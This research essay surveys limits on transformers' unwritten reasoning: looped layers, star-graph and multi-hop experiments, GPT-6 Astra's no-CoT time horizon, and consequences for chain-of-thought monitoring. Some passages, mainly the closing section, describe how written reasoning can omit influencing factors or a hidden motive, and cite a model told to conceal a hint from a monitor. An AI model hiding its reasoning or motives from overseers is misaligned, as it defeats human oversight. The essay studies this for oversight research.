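The estimate of forty is optimistic, because a pretrained model needs some of its layers to read text and choose words, and the small model may have joined edges in parallel. But even if each lookup took eight layers, Qwen 3-32B's 64 layers would have room for eight lookups, twice as many as it learned to do by direct training. Qwen 2.5-32B also has 64 layers, so the number of layers can't explain why it stopped one step earlier.

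Architecture is therefore unlikely to set the discovery limit in these models, but it could still set the execution limit. The copy of Qwen 3-32B trained at depth five scored above chance up to depth eight. Depth eight takes seven lookups, which would use nearly all of the model's layers if each lookup took eight.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer, the simplest form of recurrent depth, produces a token like this:

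1. It turns the input into vectors and passes them through k layers, as usual.
2. It feeds the resulting vectors back into the first of the same k layers.
3. After L passes, it picks a token in the usual way.

When a model runs a stack of k layers L times, the vectors go through k × L layers, although the model stores weights for only k. Some designs loop only the middle of the stack. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) gives a general formula for effective depth, which is the number of layers that run once plus the number of looped layers times the number of passes.

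In the reporting-line example, a looped transformer can use one copy of the lookup mechanism instead of three, finding Tom on the first pass, Ivo on the second and Lena on the third.

Sharing weights could also make the strategy easier to discover. A looped model has to use the same operation on every pass, which reduces the 10,000 combinations in Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation of the star-graph failure to ten. The small transformers that failed at depth four had separate weights in every layer, so their failure doesn't show whether sharing weights would help.

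Looping saves memory for weights but not computation. Raschka, who writes about language model architecture, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs 22 layers twice. Each token takes about as much computation as it would in a model with 44 separate layers. The model also has to store attention keys and values for both passes, since the vectors entering a layer differ the second time. Its developers tried sharing the keys and values between passes, which halved the storage but made the model worse. A third pass brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable.

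These are the effective depths of several open models:

| Model | Parameters | Distinct layers | Passes | Layers in series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | 32 billion | 64 | 1 | 64 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 3 billion | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Huginn-0125 | 3.5 billion | 8 | 32 for the middle four layers | 132 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 2.6 billion | 48 | 4 | 192 |

Ouro-2.6B has a twelfth of Qwen 3-32B's parameters and three times as many layers in series.

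### Looped models and deeper models

How well repeated layers replace new ones depends on the task. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi et al., 2025) compared looped transformers with deeper ones that use the same amount of computation. On addition, chained lookups and synthetic mathematics problems, a model with k layers looped L times nearly matched one with k × L distinct layers and clearly beat one with k layers run once.

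*Beyond Parameters* (2025), as Raschka summarises it, measured memorisation and reasoning separately. Looping improved multi-step mathematics but left the amount of stored information nearly unchanged, while additional parameters increased that amount. Ordinary scaling usually adds storage and layers together, so looped models can be used to tell which of the two a task depends on.

Looping can also improve general performance. Raschka describes *SMELT* (2026), in which researchers ran the middle half of the layers twice, then narrowed the model and added experts to keep computation per token and total parameters about the same. The researchers estimate that the looped models need 6.8% to 18% less training computation to reach a given loss. That gives developers a reason to use loops even if they aren't interested in latent reasoning. But lower loss on ordinary text doesn't show that a model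 can follow a longer chain of reasoning.

### When the number of passes can vary

Repeating layers a fixed number of times raises the limit on latent reasoning depth but doesn't remove it. If the model can repeat them more times on harder problems, the architecture no longer sets a fixed limit, much as a model that writes out its reasoning can write more. However, the model may not learn a procedure that keeps working as the number of repeats grows.

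In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) tested a single transformer layer that can be run any number of times. The model has to decide whether a path leads from one node to another in a graph of one-way edges. Chen trained it on paths of one to five edges, with five to eight passes through the layer, and gave feedback only on the final answer. The tests went up to 12 edges and 20 passes.

The model was perfect or nearly perfect on paths of up to eight edges when it made at least as many passes as the path had edges. Its accuracy fell to chance when it made one pass too few.

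The attention mask imposes that threshold. It lets each node's position attend only to itself and adjacent nodes, so information moves at most one edge per pass. On the path s → a → b → c → r, information about s reaches a on the first pass and r on the fourth. The model answers using only the final vectors of s and r. After three passes, r's vector can't contain anything about s, so no weights could do better than guessing. The mask also rules out doubling, which requires attention to distant nodes. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an ordinary transformer needs one pass per step.

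At ten edges, the model stayed at chance even with plenty of passes, which the mask doesn't explain. Widening the vectors from 128 to 256 raised accuracy at ten edges to 84%, and at a width of 384 all five runs scored between 88% and 100%. No version solved 12 edges. Removing the limit on serial steps thus exposed a second limit, which increasing the model's size eased, unlike the first.

A conventional transformer with about four times the parameters solved its training depths perfectly but scored 77% at six edges and no better than chance from eight onwards. Loops clearly helped on this task, where the mask forces the model to follow one edge at a time.

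Repeated passes helped less on a task closer to the star graph. Chen gave the model shuffled sentences about who is whose parent, mixed with irrelevant ones, and asked whether a stated relation between two people was right. This version has no special mask. On chains of five links, accuracy rose from 69.8% after one pass to 81.7% after 12. By nine links, it was close to chance, even with up to 20 passes. A conventional transformer with four times the parameters did about as well, so looping saved parameters but didn't let the model follow longer chains than the larger one could.

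Chen also tried rewarding the correct answer after every pass. Even when this reward made up only a tenth of the training signal, accuracy at ten edges fell from 84% to chance in the models of width 256. These models scored 65% to 70% on 12-edge paths after a single pass, when information from the start could not yet have arrived, so they must have learned a statistical shortcut. The step supervision that worked so well on star graphs gave each step its own correct intermediate node, whereas Chen's extra signal rewarded the final answer before the model could have found it.

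Huginn-0125, from Geiping and colleagues (2025), applies the same approach to a language model with 3.5 billion parameters. Raschka describes its design as two initial layers that process the input, four middle layers that run repeatedly, and two final layers that produce the output. On every pass, the middle layers receive both the initial layers' output and the result of the previous pass, so the original question stays available. Geiping and colleagues trained the model on 800 billion tokens with a randomly chosen number of passes, which lets a user choose 8, 32 or 64 passes after training. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday plausibility, mostly levelled off after about eight passes, while grade-school mathematics and programming benefited from more.

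More passes don't always improve accuracy. Wang and colleagues raised the number of passes in two Ouro models from the default of four to six and eight, and accuracy stayed about the same on most tasks. The models could write out their reasoning, so this doesn't measure latent depth, but it shows that a model can make little use of twice as much serial computation.

### Feeding a vector back as the next input

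Latent chain of thought methods such as CODI add serial depth by feeding the final layer's output vector back in as the next input instead of a written token. A thousand of these steps provide about a thousand times the serial depth of one, while looping the layers twice only doubles it.

Such depth counts as opaque only if no one can read the intermediate vectors. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, refines many tokens in parallel over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper bound of 608,016 operations on its opaque depth if its intermediate states are unreadable, which is 28.6 times the figure for the matching Gemma 4 model. The ratio falls to 1.1 if those states are readable.

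The direct-answer model that Cheng and Zhang found to do poorly on longer chains was one of five versions of the same four-layer network:

- The **direct** model answers at once.
- The **chain-of-thought** model writes out the links before answering, and had the correct links in training.
- The **pause-token** model gets six identical meaningless inputs before it answers.
- The **full-latent** model feeds its own vector back over six steps and can still see the question when it answers.
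- The **bottleneck-latent** model does the same but must answer from the six vectors alone.

The latent models did best on the longer chains, with the bottleneck version slightly ahead. The pause-token model did clearly worse. The chain-of-thought model did worst of the five, although it was highly accurate at the training lengths.

The most useful comparison is with the pause-token model, which has as many extra positions as the latent models but can process them all in parallel, so an answer token still depends on only four layers in series. In the full-latent model, the first answer token can depend on 28: four to process the question and produce the first vector, twenty to produce the other five, and four to process the last one. The advantage therefore seems to come from serial computation, not just more computation.

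However, serial computation wasn't enough on its own. Written steps also give a model more passes, but the chain-of-thought model learned to choose its first link partly by how many links led into and out of each candidate. Changing those numbers without changing the correct path changed its answers. Its written steps looked like a search but depended on a shortcut that broke down on longer chains.

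To study how the bottleneck model worked, the researchers built pairs of graphs that differed in two links and had opposite answers. They replaced the vector at one step with the vector from the other graph. This changed the answer from early steps onwards when the altered links were near the start of the chain, but only from later steps when the links were further along. A search moving outward from the start would produce this pattern. But the model wasn't following exactly one link per step, since six steps covered chains of up to 12 links and accuracy barely changed with five or seven steps.

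### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has published little about Astra's architecture. The training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data and reinforcement learning but doesn't give the number of layers or describe any loops. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released the same day, doesn't mention recurrent depth either.

The claim that Astra uses looping comes from press reports. According to Fortune (2026), The Information first reported this in the week of the release. Several OpenAI researchers, including Pachocki, criticised that report for causing undue alarm and said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka considers looping highly likely but unconfirmed. If Fortune's account is accurate, the researchers in effect confirmed it without saying how many layers repeat or how often.

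Pachocki said that the computational depth of OpenAI's frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which limits how much looping there can be. The depth could also come from more ordinary layers. Redwood Research points out that Astra's immediate predecessors may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were and still be within a factor of two of GPT-4.

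OpenAI doesn't consider architecture the main reason for Astra's stronger unwritten reasoning. One rough estimate, in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, puts that reasoning at 15 to 40 minutes of human work. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) attributes the improvement to better pretraining, which makes models "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all". In the public statement that Raschka quotes, Pachocki says that chain-of-thought monitoring is getting weaker for reasons "not contingent on architecture changes". The system card links Astra's lower monitorability mostly to shorter and less informative written reasoning.

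A model may become harder to monitor because it writes less, even if its latent depth hasn't changed. Wang and colleagues found no sign that looped models are systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. But when the researchers told Ouro-1.4B to conceal a hint it had received, increasing the number of passes from four to eight cut its monitorability score on logic problems from 77.9% to 41.8%.

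OpenAI's explanation is plausible, given how far training alone has moved the limit on star graphs. But OpenAI, which is best placed to test the explanation, has published no comparison of Astra with an otherwise identical model without loops. Its later study of monitorability linked better reasoning without chain of thought to both better pretraining and some architectural changes, so OpenAI hasn't ruled out a contribution from architecture.

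### Telling loops apart from scale

Loops make an "effect of scale" harder to define. Running the same layers twice doubles their computation per token without adding parameters, so it counts as scaling only if scale means computation per token. Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore differ twofold in serial depth, and an outsider can't detect the difference from their answers alone.

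Repeating layers could have a large effect on star-graph performance. GPT-5.4 reached depth seven, which takes six lookups if it traces back one edge at a time. Running the same layers twice would double a model's serial depth without adding parameters. If each lookup still took the same number of layers, the model could do 12 lookups and reach depth 13. If Astra reached depth 13, a larger network, better training, a second pass through the same layers, or some combination could explain it. Redwood Research reports that serial depth has grown so slowly in open models that doubling it with loops would equal years of ordinary scaling.

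An experiment with small models could show how much looping helps. It would train three versions of Xu and colleagues' eight-layer transformer on star graphs of depth four, running the layers once, twice and four times. Versions with 16 and 32 separate layers have already failed at that depth. If the looped versions succeeded, the benefit would come from reusing the same layers, since the separate layers provided just as many serial steps. If they failed too, extra serial computation would look even less important than the training signal.

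Only OpenAI can run the decisive comparison for Astra. It would need to train two models on the same data with the same number of parameters, one with loops and one without, and test both with written reasoning turned off.

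## Reasoning without written steps on stored facts and mathematics

Star-graph puzzles put every fact a model needs into the prompt and label the nodes at random. In ordinary use, a model also draws on facts and methods it learned in training. When models reason over stored facts, they fail at two steps in some experiments and find very long paths in others, depending on how they learned the facts. Without writing out any steps, the best model can now solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student well over half an hour.

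### Chains of stored facts

To answer "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" immediately, a model has to recall that Stevie Wonder sang it and then that his mother was Lula Hardaway, in one forward pass. Researchers call this a two-hop question. The name that links the hops, Stevie Wonder, doesn't appear in the question.

Stored facts cause a difficulty that facts in the prompt don't, because a transformer stores them in the weights of particular layers. If it identifies Stevie Wonder after the layer that stores the fact about his mother, it needs a second copy of that fact in a later layer. For facts in the prompt, it needs only another copy of a general lookup mechanism that works for all of them.

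Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the two hops of two-hop reasoning separately in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* They checked whether an indirect mention of a person, such as a singer, made a model recall that person internally, and then whether stronger recall made the model use what it knew about them. The first hop improved clearly with model size, but the second didn't.

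A model can also get the right answer by a shortcut, since a web page about the song may mention the singer's mother. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ruled out this shortcut by fine-tuning models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with one they knew from pretraining.

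This study only partly supports Xu and colleagues, who cite it as a sign that their depth limit may not be specific to planning. The networks can do two hops on the mixed pairs, so their failure on invented pairs probably comes from how fine-tuning stored the facts. GPT-4o also passed the star-graph test at depth four without training on the task. That takes three lookups if the model traces back edge by edge, so it's hard to see a failure at two hops as the same limit.

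Newer models are better at combining facts from pretraining. In Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop*, Gemini 3 Pro answered about 60% of two-hop questions correctly, compared with about 10% for GPT-4. Gemini 3 Pro also answered about a third of three-hop questions correctly, but every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. As with GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, these models differ in much more than size.

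The training data each extra hop needs may be a bigger obstacle than model size. Yao and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on questions with two, three and four hops. The models learned to answer all three kinds, but the data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, while the layers they needed grew linearly. Starting with questions with fewer hops reduced the data needed but didn't remove the problem, much as mixed depths helped on graph search.

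The linear growth in layers makes sense because repeated doubling needs a position in the text for each edge, so that many positions can join edges at once, and a question about stored facts leaves out the intermediate facts. The model has to look them up one after another unless training has already joined them.

### Paths through a memorised graph

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers to memorise a star graph in their weights. The models learned to find paths through the graph even when it was very large, although next-token models had failed on small star graphs given in the prompt.

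All the training examples came from one fixed graph. Some gave a node and asked for one of its neighbours, and together these covered every edge. Others gave the node at the end of a branch and asked for the whole path from the start to that node, but only for some of the branches. The test asked for the paths to the ends of the remaining branches. The model had seen the edges of those paths one at a time but never the full paths, and the prompt didn't list any edges.

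Training the model on each edge in both directions helped, because a model that learns that B follows A doesn't automatically learn that A comes before B. Adding pause tokens also helped. The researchers got the same findings with a Mamba network.

If the models had stored each edge as a separate fact, finding the first node would have taken a lookup for nearly every edge on the branch. Learning to chain that many lookups from the final result alone should take time that grows exponentially with their number, as in Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation of the original failure. Noroozizadeh and colleagues therefore compare two ways of storing a graph. In each, the model scores how strongly node u is connected to node v:

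associative memory: score = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

geometric memory: score = Φ(u)ᵀ Φ(v)

Φ(u) is the vector that represents node u. In associative memory, these vectors are arbitrary, and the matrix W works as a table of which nodes are neighbours. In geometric memory, the arrangement of the vectors holds the information instead of a table, and nodes on the same branch can have similar vectors even if they never appeared together in training.

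A simplified version of the earlier three-branch graph shows how this saves steps. Suppose that training arranges the vectors like this:

| Branch | First node | Second node | End node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 2, 7 | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
| 4, 8, 1 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |
| 3, 10, 6 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 3) |

To find the way to node 1, the model multiplies node 1's vector by the vector of each of the start node's three neighbours. Node 4 scores 3, and nodes 9 and 3 score 0, so the answer is node 4. The model makes the three comparisons in parallel without tracing the branch, so it would need no more rounds if the branch were a hundred edges long.

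Linear algebra explains how single edges can lead to this kind of arrangement. Let A be the matrix with a 1 for every pair of neighbours and a 0 everywhere else. Aˡ then counts the routes of l edges between each pair of nodes. Every eigenvector of A is also an eigenvector of Aˡ, with its eigenvalue raised to the power l. Over five edges, an eigenvalue of 2 becomes 32, while an eigenvalue of 1 stays at 1. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues therefore describe the graph's long-range shape, as do node vectors built mainly from them. Noroozizadeh and colleagues show how training favours such vectors in a very simple network. It is still unknown why training does so in a full transformer, where a plain table would fit the training data just as well.

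The model has in effect done the serial work during training instead of when answering. The same happened with Roy and Saparov's grids, where a model that had learned the coordinates didn't need to follow a path. Xu and colleagues' puzzle prevents this by using new random labels every time. A depth of seven on star graphs is therefore a poor guide to how far a model can connect things it has studied thoroughly, and a better one for things it has only just read, such as the files in an unfamiliar project.

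Geometric memory retrieves facts only approximately and may link unrelated things. So far, the evidence for this kind of reasoning is limited to symbolic tasks, and results on natural language have been mixed. The failure on pairs of invented facts suggests that brief fine-tuning doesn't reliably produce a useful geometric arrangement.

### Mathematics without written working

The largest reported gains in unwritten reasoning are in mathematics, where 凤凰网 reported a jump from 6-minute to 40-minute problems in AISI's tests. When Astra came out in September, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that it seemed to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head" (TNW, 2026).

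AISI's tests are part of a wider effort to track how easily people can oversee AI agents. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

The minutes are estimates of how difficult the problems are, not of how long the model took. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt (2025) asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, how long each problem would take the median participant in the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. He found the answers roughly reasonable but listed the method as an important caveat. AISI may have made its estimates differently, and its reference student is a strong competitor, who might be faster than the median AIME participant. The same problem could therefore count as ten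 minutes in one study and fifteen in the other.

To turn results into a single number, researchers usually fit a curve for the probability p that a model solves a problem that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

Here h is the time horizon, the problem length (in human time) at which the model succeeds half the time, and s controls how quickly success falls as problems get longer. On a suite of 31 short-answer tasks, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* gives a horizon of 2.5 hours with s at only 0.28. This curve is so flat that success is only 80% even on one-minute problems. Human time is evidently a weak predictor of Astra's success across tasks.

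Astra's horizon is hard to estimate because it gets nearly everything right on many of the tasks, and the suite has few long ones. The researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with problems of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. When they instead removed the tasks that Astra had nearly mastered, the estimate was 9 minutes. Their overall estimate of 15 to 40 minutes depends heavily on such choices.

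Results for single tasks don't need imaginary data:

| Task | Accuracy | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77% | 24 minutes | 17 to 41 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) | 55% | 5.7 minutes | 2.6 minutes to 1.6 hours |
| Sudoku | 31% | 1.5 minutes | 1.3 to 1.7 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 78% | 1.2 minutes | 50 seconds to 2.1 minutes |
| Tower of London (moving balls between pegs to reach a target pattern) | 70% | 17 seconds | 14 to 23 seconds |
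| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 15% | 15 seconds | 7 to 25 seconds |

The same post mentions an AISI estimate of 30 minutes for Astra, which is close to the 40-minute mathematics figure. The 10-minute difference is small compared with the rise from 6 minutes. But the horizon on mathematics is about 85 times as long as the horizon on the Tower of London, a planning task.

OpenAI's November study of monitorability closely ties unwritten reasoning to gains in pretraining. The study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the Russian business publication Инк. Инк reports that architecture, training methods and the wish to save computation also made the models' reasoning less transparent.

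The link to pretraining is important evidence that scaling, in the broad sense, improves unwritten reasoning. But it doesn't separate the effect of model size from the effects of better data or longer training, and a model can improve at unwritten reasoning without being able to carry out more steps in sequence.

### Why minutes of work aren't latent steps

A model may need a much shorter chain of reasoning to solve a hard problem than a student who works line by line for 40 minutes. One example is finding the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 13.

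The slowest method is to keep multiplying by 7 and taking the remainder. That takes 99 multiplications, each of which needs the result of the one before. Repeated squaring gives 7², 7⁴, 7⁸ and so on up to 7⁶⁴ in six multiplications, and two more combine 7⁶⁴, 7³² and 7⁴ into 7¹⁰⁰. Someone who remembers that 7¹² leaves a remainder of 1 can ignore 96 of the hundred sevens. Only 7⁴ is left, which takes two squarings. (The answer is 9.)

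The same problem can therefore take 99 multiplications, eight or two, depending on what the solver knows. A model that has read millions of solutions knows many such facts. It may also recognise a whole problem as a variant of one it has seen and go almost directly to the answer. Better pretraining should help models learn more facts and recognise more problems, so we'd expect OpenAI's finding even if latent depth had barely changed.

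Parallel computation also reduces the number of serial steps a problem needs. A student counting the two-digit primes that end in 3 checks 13, 23, 33 and so on up to 93, one at a time. A transformer can check all nine numbers at once and then count the six that are prime. Adding more cases would take the student longer but would hardly increase the serial depth the model needs. Astra scores higher on mathematics with filler tokens, which suggests that this parallelism matters in practice.

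Conversely, some long chains take people very little time. A person with a pencil could trace a star-graph branch of depth eight in about a minute, but GPT-5.4 couldn't do it reliably without written steps. A puzzle like this leaves a model nothing to recall, which may help explain why Astra's shortest horizons in the table are on puzzles with new arrangements each time.

A model could therefore improve greatly at mathematics while gaining only a little latent depth. If the number of serial steps instead grew in proportion to human time, going from 6 minutes to 40 would take nearly seven times as many steps. Given Pachocki's factor-of-two limit on computational depth, that would be possible only if earlier models had left most of their depth unused. The star-graph results suggest that some models do leave a lot unused, so this is possible, but recall, parallel work and shortcuts are a simpler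 explanation for much of the gain.

They don't explain all of it. Astra answered every question in a lookup task with chains of up to ten links, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports clearly better performance on tasks that require serial reasoning, including ARC-AGI and a hashing task. Astra has probably improved on both measures, though it is unknown by how much on the one that star graphs test. The mathematics results are consistent with a limit of seven steps in GPT-5.4, but they can't show what Astra's limit is.

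An experimenter could separate the effects of step count and human solving time with problems that vary the number of steps and the work per step independently. One version would give the model several random tables that each turn one symbol into another, and ask for the result of applying them in a stated order. The tables would be new each time, so the model couldn't recall the result. Replacing each table with a two-digit multiplication would make every step take a person longer without adding steps. If Astra's accuracy fell mainly with the number of steps, serial depth would be the main constraint, but if it fell mainly with total human time, that time would be the better measure.

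Redwood Research has proposed that AI companies share how much latent reasoning their architectures allow. An outsider who knew Astra's serial depth could at least work out the longest chain of reasoning it could possibly complete before writing a token.

### From a depth limit to oversight

Xu and colleagues argue that if models can do only a few reasoning steps latently, they have to write out any plan that needs more, and an overseer can then read it. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, models would need to write out their reasoning rather than merely tend to.

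In the abstract, Xu and colleagues make their conclusion conditional on similar limits holding more broadly, but in an appendix they write that their work confirms that writing out reasoning is a fundamental necessity. The evidence supports only the conditional version, because the experiments cover one puzzle without shortcuts, while real tasks often have them. A model trained thoroughly on a domain may have connected the domain's facts in advance, as with the memorised star graph, and may need few steps to plan within it.

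How much written reasoning a task requires also depends on the model. In earlier OpenAI research, a fairly small model that reasoned at length in writing reportedly sometimes matched a more powerful one that wrote little. The smaller model was easier to monitor but used more computation. A later model may not need written steps for a task that its predecessor couldn't do without them.

Even when a model must reason in writing, its text may leave out what an overseer needs to know, as Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) show in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They examined diagnoses that a model could reach only with written reasoning, and checked whether the reasoning mentioned the patient facts that influenced the result.

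Their method compares how often a model gives the correct diagnosis with and without a particular fact in the patient's record. Call these rates p₁ and p₀. The share of correct answers that depended on the fact is then at least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If a model is right 50% of the time when the record gives the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't, R is 0.2. Sex must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers, so informative reasoning should mention its influence at least that often. To make sure the written reasoning was necessary, the researchers kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without it.

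On a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of these correct answers, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never mentioned either one. The researchers found failures in four models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families.

The method gives a rate over many answers and can't identify which individual answers the fact influenced. It also assumes that a fact with a sizeable effect is important enough that the reasoning should mention it. The task is only a proxy for what overseers care about, because a diagnosis isn't misbehaviour. But the result doesn't depend on the model having made up a justification afterwards, because the model couldn't have given the answer before it wrote the reasoning.

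A limit on latent reasoning depth does not ensure that a model writes down everything that influences its decision. In an example from Bürger and colleagues, a model needs written steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but can then take the patient's age into account in a single forward pass. With a limit of seven latent steps, or even two, the model would have to write out the conversion but could leave out the influence of age. If a bad motive similarly affects a decision only at the end of a long calculation, the model would have to write out the calculation but not the motive.

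Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared models that reason in text with models that reason in a few internal vectors, and tested whether a monitor could tell that a model had relied on a hint. The monitor's success depended more on the task, and on how much access it had to the model's internals, than on whether the model reasoned in text. The study tested only one kind of influence, though, and a model may need very few steps to use a hint.

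Limits on latent reasoning depth give stronger support for overseeing models through their written reasoning when the plans are long. Bürger and colleagues define several levels of necessity. At the highest level, a model needs at least m consecutive forward passes devoted mainly to whatever the monitor is looking for. They expect written reasoning to become informative when m is large enough, but they haven't tested this level.

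A depth limit helps determine m. Suppose a harmful plan takes 30 lookups, each of which depends on the last. A model that can do six per forward pass needs at least five passes, and an ordinary transformer has to carry the results between passes in written tokens. A model that can do 15 needs only two passes, with one written result between them. Raising the limit, even without removing it, can therefore leave an overseer very little to read.
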